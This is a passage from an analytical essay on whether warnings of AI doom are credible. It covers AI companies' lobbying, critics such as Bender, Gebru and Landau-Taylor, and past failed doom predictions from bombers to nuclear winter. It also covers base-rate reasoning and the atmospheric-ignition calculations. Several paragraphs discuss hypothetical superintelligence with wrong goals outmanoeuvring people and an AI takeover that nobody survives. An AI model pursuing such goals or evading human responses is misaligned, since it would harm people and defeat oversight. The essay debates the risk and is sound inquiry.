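If the charge is right, the companies that warn most about AI doom should support binding rules, particularly ones that small rivals would struggle to meet, and resist rules that fall mainly on themselves. The first of two tests in California was SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites the bill as an example of alarmist framing. It would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and exposed large companies to legal liability. It covered only models that cost more than $100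 million to train, which would have spared nearly all small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic sought amendments and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

A milder successor, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. In March 2025, OpenAI had already asked the White House to protect cooperating AI companies from state laws. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

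Political donations split the same way. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state AI rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal fits the charge that AI companies warn of doom to bring about regulation that keeps rivals out, but OpenAI's conduct in 2025 does not, because the company spent that year trying to avoid regulation. Anthropic both warns about AI and supports binding rules, which also fits the charge. However, the rules it supported burden companies like Anthropic most, and a company that sincerely feared the technology would have supported them too.

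The charge is stronger against the call for a slowdown that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk joined in September 2026. Whether the proposal serves the leading companies depends on whom it would bind. An equal slowdown for every company would keep the leaders ahead, while a limit on only the most advanced models would let others catch up.

### Harms that already have victims

Bender and Hanna respond to estimates of p(doom) by pointing to people whom automated systems have already harmed. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in January 2020 because facial-recognition software had matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a thief. In 2023, after another match, they held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours over a car theft, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the footage was visibly not pregnant. Schoolchildren use "undressing" apps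 to make fake pornography of their classmates. In Gaza the Israeli army used a system called The Gospel to select bombing targets much faster than before.

Bender and Hanna point out that none of these would count towards anyone's p(doom), nor would AI's energy use. In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, they say that people worried about humanity's future should build political will to cut carbon emissions, but that the industry is racing towards ever larger models.

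The science journalist Adam Becker makes a similar complaint in his book *More Everything Forever*. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, fears of a rogue AI displace essential work on urgent problems. In Tech Policy Press' *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Becker points out that powerful people's short-term interests often conflict with humanity's. His review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Karpf discusses with him in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, is titled "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". A useful idiot is sincere but serves somebody else's purposes, so Becker's charge does not depend on anyone lying.

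Natasha Lennard, writing in The Intercept six days after Coxon's resignation, also thinks that speculating about executives' beliefs is a waste of time. She argues that, whatever they believe, talk of existential risk is "highly convenient" for them because it lets them avoid addressing known harms. She finds the timing suspicious, since the warnings came just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and New York was restricting AI in classrooms. She adds that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from spending on AI safety too.

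The timing Lennard describes also counts somewhat against her argument. Opposition to data centres grew during three years of prominent doom talk, so the talk can't have distracted everyone. She could answer that the opposition would have grown faster without such talk. Experiments are a better test of that than the order of events, and researchers have run some.

Distraction is more plausible among officials, whose time is limited. Bareis and colleagues argue that attention given to one possible future always takes attention away from something else. A senator who spends a hearing on p(doom) isn't spending it on Williams's arrest. But the same is true of every other subject on the agenda, so it isn't a reason to put one danger ahead of another.

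### Builders and doomers from one small world

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026) that the industry invented the terms in which everyone now debates AI. He says that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose machines ordinary people cannot understand, and now seems to believe it. He complains that journalists rarely asked how Coxon and Hubinger could know what they claimed. When Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the interviewer replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

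Ball is right that knowing how to train a network does not make someone good at forecasting the end of the world. The forecast also depends on how diseases spread, how governments respond and how fast factories can change, and an AI researcher may know little about any of these. But the industry did not invent the story. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Ball mentions, appeared the year before OpenAI was founded. The people who gave the warnings also influenced the people who built the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak, according to the magazine Arc, and the investor Peter Thiel helped pay for Yudkowsky's institute.

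Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have given this world a name, "TESCREAL", from the initials of seven movements:

- Transhumanism wants to enhance human bodies and minds.
- Extropianism and cosmism look forward to spreading new kinds of mind through space.
- Singularitarianism expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Rationalism, in this sense, is the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.
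- Effective altruism tries to do the most good that evidence and argument can identify.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres ask why companies treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level ability at almost everything, as an obvious goal. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, they trace the values behind this goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They believe much of that movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people survives. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they also object that AGI is too undefined for anyone to test its safety properly, whereas engineers can test a system with a defined purpose.

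Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that AI's boosters and its doomers have common origins. If so, their public quarrel is a disagreement within one tradition, and both sides assume that superintelligence is the subject that matters.

The main objection is that Gebru and Torres mistake shared premises for a shared ideology. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that Silicon Valley leaves unspoken, such as the belief that human minds are nothing special. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that a medieval peasant would notice, and they still want different things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen, another supposed TESCREAList, thinks that anyone who delays AI is responsible for deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without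 accepting transhumanism.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within thirty years, whatever they think about future generations. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, and so agrees with Yudkowsky on the policy that would cost the companies most.

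### What eighty-one papers take for granted

Bareis and colleagues examined the academic literature on AI and existential risk for unstated assumptions. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI along with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search returned 233 results, which fell to 188 after they removed duplicates and to 110 after they checked the abstracts. At least two of the three reviewers then read each paper, using a list of questions about its definition of AI, its predicted timing of disaster and the conditions it gave for disaster to occur. They dropped 29 papers that did not meet their criteria, mainly that a paper be in English and chiefly about existential risk, leaving 81.

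They found four habits of thought:

- Authors present AI as a rival to humans and infer general ability from games and narrow tests.
- A considerable proportion connect the loss of control with consciousness or self-awareness, and tend to assume that more computing power will produce it.
- Dates and probabilities are very common. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another gives a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years.
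- Almost nobody discusses the chips, money, ownership and politics on which AI depends.

The exceptions include David Thorstad's argument that physical limits on hardware and declining research productivity make runaway growth unlikely, and Leggett's paper, which compares uncontrollable AI with a corporate economy that pursues profit above everything. Bareis and colleagues conclude that most of the imagined futures are "wishful worries", more pleasant to think about than present troubles, and that policymakers should not prioritize them.

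The review is good evidence that these habits appear in peer-reviewed work, but weaker evidence of how common they are, because the reviewers mostly write "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" without giving counts. They also note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and their method excluded most of those. They suspect that critics publish in journals that the two databases don't cover.

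A weak assumption in some papers doesn't refute arguments that don't rely on it. Russell's point about the coffee robot, for example, doesn't assume that machines are conscious. Neglecting chips and money is a more serious fault, because both limit how fast an AI system could improve itself.

The review also cannot show that doom talk serves companies. Bareis and colleagues say that powerful companies promote the idea of AGI to raise their value, but they give no figures on who paid for the 81 papers. They also name Andreessen among those who moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with his campaign against people who want to slow AI down.

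### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The simplest reply to these critics is that many people who warn of AI doom gain nothing from AI sales. Bengio is a university professor. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

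Senator Bernie Sanders does not sell AI and has spent his career on workers' rights, but he has taken up the warnings too. A guest on Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, said that Sanders had swallowed the idea "hook, line, and sinker". The guest may be right, since people can sincerely repeat a company's advertising. But a critic who makes this argument is no longer explaining the warning by the speaker's interests, and so needs to show that the warning is wrong.

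A speaker's financial interest, like a religious origin, affects only how much weight the speaker's word deserves. If a tobacco executive had said in 1955 that cigarettes kill, listeners would have had more reason to believe him than a rival industry making the same claim, because the admission would have hurt his sales. An AI executive's warning deserves the same extra weight only if it is bad for business. Judging by the evidence from 2025 and 2026, such warnings probably don't help business much, so they deserve some weight, though less than warnings from people who gave up money to speak.

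When Anthropic's employees spoke out, the computer scientist Cal Newport addressed the substance of the warnings. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence.

Bender and Hanna also need to show that the danger is imaginary, because p(doom) is not a ruse if the danger is real. They argue that AI is far less capable than its sellers claim. The blogger benthams, in *"The AI Con" Con*, replies that their description would have been accurate in 2020 and that they admit to not using the technology they discuss. If AI is now more capable than they describe, companies may be profiting from a real danger.

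## Do failed predictions of technological doom count against this one?

One argument against AI doom, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that people have often predicted that technology would destroy the world and have so far been wrong. Ben Landau-Taylor makes a careful version of this argument in his Palladium essay on the "techno-apocalypse". He thinks industrial society has produced a series of such predictions since 1918, so people should demand a complete argument before they believe the next one.

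### How an apocalypse comes and goes

Landau-Taylor finds almost no predictions of technological doom from before the First World War. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918, nearly every thinker in the West suddenly feared that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. The war had shocked them all the more because many had believed that humanity was outgrowing war. After 1945 people feared particular technologies and expected civilisation to end within their own lifetimes.

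He thinks each popular apocalypse goes through much the same stages:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough. They are usually right about this. Enough radioactive cobalt, spread over the whole Earth, really would kill everyone outside a shelter.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions. The careful ones say that it is only a model or a scenario.
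3. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the qualifications.
4. Twenty or thirty years pass without the disaster, and most people lose interest. Nobody announces that the apocalypse is off.

He thinks the mistake is inferring "happening soon" from "possible in principle". He finds the same mistake in the case for AI doom, and cites *AI 2027*, whose title needed a clarification that the year was not a firm forecast.

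The cycle describes how people come to hold a belief and then drop it, which they could do whether or not the danger was real. If the public gets bored with AI doom by 2050, that will be weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology may destroy civilisation one day and that the danger is closer now than in 1918, but he doesn't think the technology of 2026 is especially close to doing it. So the argument has to rest on the past predictions, which failed for quite different reasons.

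### The bomber

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He had twice been Prime Minister but was then Lord President of the Council, a Cabinet post with no major duties (Airminded). In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) argued that because bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, the defenders of a large town would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, often in cloud, and might catch only the odd aeroplane. He said the only real defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He ended by telling the young men of Europe whom to blame when the next war came and European civilisation was "wiped out, as it will be".

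This view was mainstream. Clement Attlee, then a Labour opposition member (Landau-Taylor mistakenly calls him Prime Minister), said in the same debate that air warfare would wipe out civilisation unless governments restrained it.

The next war came seven years later. Baldwin was right that countries at war would bomb civilians, and Landau-Taylor credits the interwar pessimists with foreseeing this. But they badly overestimated the effect. In 1937 British planners expected sixty days of bombing to kill 600,000 people, according to Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets. He thinks new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less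 than a tenth of the deaths in the Second World War.

Baldwin's argument that bombers would always get through assumed that defenders had to look for them by eye. In 1935 British scientists showed that radio waves could detect an aeroplane miles away, and by 1940 controllers were using radar to direct fighter pilots. Baldwin also expected every convention to break down in war, including the 1925 ban on poison gas, yet the European powers never dropped gas on each other's cities.

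His warning may have been one reason his prediction failed. Winston Churchill agreed in March 1933 that air power might end civilisation, but complained that the speech had caused alarm without offering any guidance. He urged Britain to "concentrate upon air defence with great vigour", according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Britain did so within a few years. We can't know how much of that effort came from fear of the bomber, but a government that thought bombers were harmless would hardly have paid for a chain of radar stations.

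### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a calculation of what a nuclear war would do to the weather. Burning cities would send up huge amounts of soot. Sunlight would heat the soot and the air around it, and both would rise above the clouds, where rain could not wash the soot out. The soot would then block sunlight for years, and crops would fail even in countries that had not been bombed. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, recalls that scientists predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer.

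Landau-Taylor dismisses this. He says that activist scientists built speculative models to frighten world leaders, and that the models did badly when tested against real events. As evidence, he cites the burning oil wells in Kuwait in 1991, whose smoke did not reach the stratosphere, and the Canadian wildfires of 2017, whose smoke did reach it but disappeared much faster than the models had predicted.

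Landau-Taylor is right about Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke could ruin harvests in Asia, and he later listed this among his own mistakes. The Canadian fires are much weaker evidence for Landau-Taylor, and in one respect they count against him. Yu, Toon and colleagues, in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, tracked that smoke with satellites and balloons. It rose from 12 to 23 kilometres in two months because the sun heated the soot in it, as nuclear winter models predict. The smoke lasted only about 150 days, compared with 250 in a standard model, but that model left out the chemical reactions that destroy organic particles, and this smoke was 98% organic. Most studies of nuclear winter had already assumed that the organic part would vanish quickly, and had counted only the black soot, which those reactions do not destroy. The organic smoke lasted surprisingly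 long compared with that assumption.

The study still leaves plenty of room for doubt. In nuclear winter models, smoke from burning cities rises to 50 kilometres or more, much higher than the wildfire smoke rose, and a forest fire can't show how much soot a city would produce. Owen Toon, who co-wrote both this study and the 1983 paper, conceded in *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that the cooling might last somewhat less long than modelled. Eos quoted two scientists from outside the team who thought the result supported the theory, but both had previously written papers on nuclear winter with members of the team.

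In Ross's account, large studies in the later 1980s predicted less severe freezing than the most extreme forecasts had, but supported the general finding. Interest fell when the Cold War ended and revived in 2007, when climate scientists began to model smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. Forecasts now differ widely. *Extinction of the human species* cites one group that expects more than five billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States, mostly from hunger, and another that expects far less soot and a milder outcome.

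Congress requested an official review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own. It found that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals, and suggested that a large war today might involve about 2,000. Some of the greatest uncertainties were about what would burn in a modern city and what the fires would give off. Ross reads the review as showing that scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether it would get there. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

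Each side questions the other's motives, though this doesn't help determine how high the soot would rise. Landau-Taylor points to the activism of the people who invented the theory. Ross replies, in effect, that the theory's harshest critics work at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, which have their own reasons to doubt that using those weapons would be suicidal.

Nuclear winter doesn't belong on a list of failed predictions, because it is a claim about what would follow a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of how to feed people after such a disaster, notes that no empirical data exist on how severe a nuclear winter would be. The popular version, in which everybody dies, did fail, but the scientific version is untested.

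The central claim about AI is also conditional, because Yudkowsky and Soares say what would happen if anyone built superintelligence. The years in which nobody builds it are not evidence for or against that claim, though they do count against people who said that superintelligence would have arrived by now.

### Grey goo

Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He calculated that if each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though he added that they would run out of chemicals long before then. But a tough enough machine that lived in the open on plants and sunlight might spread and crowd out other living things. People came to call this scenario grey goo.

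In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the fear to a much larger audience in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Only a large government could build a nuclear bomb, because the materials were rare and the plants enormous, but the new technologies might need little more than knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

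Drexler changed his mind about grey goo, though not about nanotechnology. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory for building things out of molecules would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. It could sit on a desk and stop when its supplies ran out. Someone would have to design grey goo on purpose, which would be difficult and unprofitable. They still thought people might misuse molecular manufacturing, for example to make weapons. By then Drexler regretted the phrase "grey goo", according to TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*. The Royal Society looked into the scenario after Prince Charles raised it and concluded that it was too remote to concern regulators.

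Landau-Taylor puts grey goo among the niche scenarios that never really frightened the public. It still fits his early stages very well, since a calculation that was correct on its assumptions became a story about the end of the world. The story faded partly because its inventor looked at how engineers would build such machines and found that they had no reason to build the dangerous kind, not just because people got tired of waiting.

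For a while it looked possible that the same would be true of AI, since a chatbot that answers questions is something like a desktop printer, in that it runs only when someone uses it. But companies now compete to sell systems that work alone for hours and decide their own next steps, so the commercial incentives that made grey goo unlikely now favor building autonomous AI. This is also why some of the warnings in Joy's essay have held up better than others. Hardly anyone now worries about nanotechnology, but engineered pathogens and AI are the two largest risks on Toby Ord's list.

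### Warnings that people acted on

Some predictions of disaster fail because people believe them and act to prevent it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would drift up and destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. A NASA team later simulated a world in which nobody had acted, and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065.

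Speakers at a conference on doomsday in Vienna in November 2026 used ozone depletion and acid rain to argue that a warning can achieve something even when the disaster doesn't happen. Someone who knew only that the ozone layer was still there might count the warning about it as a false alarm. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), a warning can prompt useful action if it describes credible consequences and a way to prevent them.

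Landau-Taylor's own list contains several cases like this. He counts pollution among the apocalypses that never arrived, and says that the normal operation of industry solved the problem. But in the next paragraph he explains that most wealthy countries *mandated* the filters, incinerators and lined landfills during the 1970s. Those governments were responding to public alarm, some of it exaggerated, which was useful even though it was wrong about the end of the world.

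But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning saved us, so the claim needs evidence. That evidence can be hard to get, as the year 2000 computer fault shows. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, and a computer that read "00" as 1900 might miscalculate a pension or shut down a plant. Some people expected power cuts, empty shops and worse. Companies and governments spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little happened.

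Engineers who repaired the millennium bug say that little went wrong because the repairs worked. They can cite faults that were missed, such as a program at a hospital in Sheffield that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of Down's syndrome. Sceptics reply that Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few problems. The engineers answer that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Both sides probably have a point, since the bug was real and worth fixing but was never very likely to make society collapse. There is much less room for dispute about ozone, because the gas, the hole and the recovery have all been measured.

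AI could become another such case. If governments restrict the most dangerous systems and nothing terrible happens, people in 2050 will argue about whether the restrictions were needed.

### What ten failures can prove

*Fear of AI is this century's overpopulation scare* (Big Think, 2023) dismisses Yudkowsky's warnings about AI by comparing them to the biologist Paul Ehrlich's failed predictions. Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. World population has since more than doubled, and the famines he predicted did not come. The article concludes that "history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich".

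Suppose ten people each predicted a technological apocalypse, and all ten were wrong. If each prediction independently had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of ten failures would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. That is too small to take seriously, so such predictions are not right half the time. The chance of ten failures would be about 35% if each prediction had a 10% chance of coming true, and about 90% if each had a 1% chance.

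A website called the Doomsday Scoreboard had counted 278 failed doomsday predictions by January 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Prophets of Doom* (2026).

| Chance that each prediction comes true | Chance that all 10 fail | Chance that all 278 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 35% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 76% |

How far ten failed predictions of technological doom should lower someone's estimate for the next one depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that such predictions come true 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. Her estimate for the next prediction starts at about 20% and falls to 3.5% after ten failures, mostly because the failures all but rule out the 50% rate. Another reader considers only the 10% and 1% rates, and thinks them equally likely. His estimate starts at 5.5% and also falls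 to 3.5%.

The record of failed predictions therefore counts most against people who take prophets at their word. It is a good reason to distrust anyone's feeling of near-certainty, including Yudkowsky's. It counts much less against Hubinger, who puts the risk at somewhat over 10%. When people give accurate warnings of a 10% risk, about nine in ten of the disasters they warn of should not happen, so that many misses would not show that their warnings were bad.

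Ten failed predictions also count for less than ten independent failures if they had a common source, and Landau-Taylor stresses that they did. He sees a single conviction, that industry must end in ruin, behind the fear of radiation and then of nuclear winter, and behind the fear of pollution and then of warming. He also notes that Ehrlich promoted both the population scare and nuclear winter. If he is right, the record is closer to two or three independent failures than to ten, so the more convincing his account is, the less evidence each failure adds.

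With 278 failures, a 10% rate becomes unbelievable, and even 1% looks doubtful. But the Scoreboard includes religious prophecies, such as a South African preacher's claim that the faithful would rise to heaven in September 2025. It also tracked a 1960 paper in which the physicist Heinz von Foerster calculated that human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date he chose partly because it was his birthday. Arithmetic cannot determine whether these belong in the same count as Baldwin's speech.

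### A record that only survivors can keep

The record has another weakness, but only for predictions of total extinction. If one of them had come true, nobody would be left to write it down, so historians can find only failures, however dangerous the past was. The same observation selection effect complicates the record of natural hazards.

Suppose that on each of 2,000 planets like Earth, people invent ten technologies that might kill everyone. Each invention carries a 10% risk of doing so on half the planets and a 1% risk on the other half. About 350 of the dangerous planets and 900 of the safer ones survive all ten. Historians on every surviving planet see the same record of ten failed predictions of extinction, and those on the dangerous planets dismiss the predictions as confidently as the others do.

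Philosophers disagree about what the historians should conclude. One view is that the ten failures are no evidence about the risk of extinction, because a historian would have seen them on either kind of planet. Another is that survival itself is evidence, since 72% of the survivors live on safe planets. John Leslie's story of the firing squad supports this second view. Fifty marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and all of them miss. He couldn't have observed anything else, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. On this view, the selection effect doesn't change the sums above.

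The dispute matters less than it seems because most of the famous predictions would have left witnesses. If Baldwin had been right, somebody in America or Australia would have written the history of Europe's ruin, and if Ehrlich had been right, survivors of the famines would still be talking about them. Those failures are ordinary evidence and are enough to refute the idea that prophets of doom are usually right. The effect applies to predictions that would have left no witnesses, such as the fear in the 1940s that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, or the fear of an AI takeover that nobody survives.

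We can also get around the bias by looking for disasters that nearly killed everyone. If technology often came close to exterminating humanity, it should sometimes have killed a third or a half of us, and plenty of people would have survived to record it. Nothing since 1918 comes near that. This is evidence of safety from dangers that vary in scale, like wars and epidemics, but much weaker evidence of safety from a danger that would do little harm until it killed everyone, which is how Yudkowsky describes superintelligence.

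### Which past cases resemble AI

All these calculations need a reference class, a group of past cases to compare the new case with. The method works well when everyone agrees on the group. An insurer, for example, estimates how likely a new driver is to crash by looking at other drivers of the same age. With AI, people disagree about which group to use, and the choice largely determines the answer.

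If AI doom belongs with earlier predictions that the world would end, the record is 278 failures and no successes. But that record could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. If AI belongs with electricity and the internet, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, the record is also reassuring, because people adapted to each of them over decades. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2008, compared AI with the beginnings of farming and industry. Growth sped up enormously both times, and no single inventor took over the world.

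People who expect the worst point instead to how badly other human species and most large animals fared when *Homo sapiens* arrived, and how badly the peoples of the Americas fared when Europeans did. However, these cases aren't clean examples of superior intelligence. *Extinction of the human species* attributes the loss of some 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas to epidemics, and the Europeans who brought the diseases were no more intelligent than the people who died of them.

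Sceptics have also often been wrong when they confidently said that something could not happen. According to Big Think's *We are spectacularly bad at predicting the future*, Albert Einstein said in 1934 that there was no sign nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. Eleven years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Enthusiasts have made many mistakes too, and forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

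People on the LessWrong forum call this exchange "reference class tennis". More examples won't settle it, so it is more useful to ask why the earlier predictions failed and whether the same reasons apply to AI. Baldwin was wrong mainly because the weapon did less damage than he feared and defences against it improved. Ehrlich was wrong because farmers learned to grow far more food. Grey goo never came because nobody had a reason to make it, and the ozone layer survived because governments banned the gases in time.

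Most of these reasons depend on people having time to respond to a problem, such as famine or ozone depletion, that did not respond to them. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be different, because it could anticipate what people were going to do. The bomber is the closest of the old cases, since an intelligent enemy was flying it and kept changing his tactics, yet the defences mostly held. But the enemy in 1940 was no cleverer than the defenders, who had also had five years' warning and could survive losing many battles while they learned.

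## Can a doomsday claim be checked before the event?

Past predictions are a poor guide to a new technology, so it would be better to test the claim itself before anyone takes the risk. Physicists have done this at least twice, by calculating whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the air and whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 about eight physicists were working at Berkeley on the theory of an atomic bomb when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the bomb laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los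 Alamos, studied the problem and found the idea "just incredibly unlikely". He told the story in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

A fire in the air spreads if fusion adds energy faster than radiation carries it away, and otherwise dies out. The radiation comes from electrons in the hot air and escapes because air is transparent to it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the comparison in an August 1946 report, LA-602. Wherever they were unsure of the physics, they chose the assumption that made a disaster seem more likely. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that practically every collision led to fusion.

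The losses still exceeded the gains. According to Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, fusion at 11 billion kelvin would return only a thousandth of the energy lost. Real bombs briefly reach tens of millions of degrees. The margin shrank as the assumed temperature rose, and at around 100 billion kelvin the losses were less than three times the gains. But to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a fission bomb would have to burn more than a thousand tonnes of fuel with perfect efficiency, whereas the Hiroshima bomb burned less than a kilogram. Even with that much fuel, the hot electrons would lose extra energy to light, through an effect Compton had discovered, and this would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

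The three physicists allowed for a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They also warned that a fire that stopped after a few hundred metres might still contaminate the whole atmosphere with radioactivity.

LA-602 came thirteen months after Trinity, the first atomic test, which took place in July 1945. The people who went ahead with the test relied on earlier calculations by Bethe, Konopinski and others. In October 1945, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from what they knew. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, LA-602 stayed secret until 1973, so outsiders could not check its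 reasoning before then.

Later work has strengthened the conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of twenty million megatons.

### Three in a million

The most famous number from this episode, three in a million, comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in a Sunday magazine in 1959, not from LA-602. According to the passage that Yiu quotes, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculation "proved the figures slightly less". The number was therefore the highest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was supposedly lower.

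People have since repeated the figure in several versions. Horgan gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), an AI paper, gives three in a hundred thousand, which is ninety times Horgan's figure, though it also calls the story apocryphal.

Bethe rejected them all. He said Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and wrote in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In the 1991 interview he called the fear "absolute nonsense" and said Compton kept worrying because he never saw the calculations. But in March 1946, when the public was asking whether bombs could make the air or the sea explode, Bethe (1946) had called the concern "very well taken" and worth examining in great detail.

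Bethe was right that the physics doesn't yield a figure like three in a million. LA-602 calculates a ratio of two rates of energy. To turn that ratio into a probability, someone would also have to judge how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, designers from Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this error to show that a serious calculation by experts in a hard science can go badly wrong even when they know the stakes are high.

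### Black holes, strangelets and empty space

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in a published comment that the machine could not credibly make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he then added, apparently as an afterthought, that it might produce lumps of a new kind of matter. Wilczek called a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

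Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways in which the machine might destroy the world:

- A tiny black hole forms, settles inside the Earth and swallows it.
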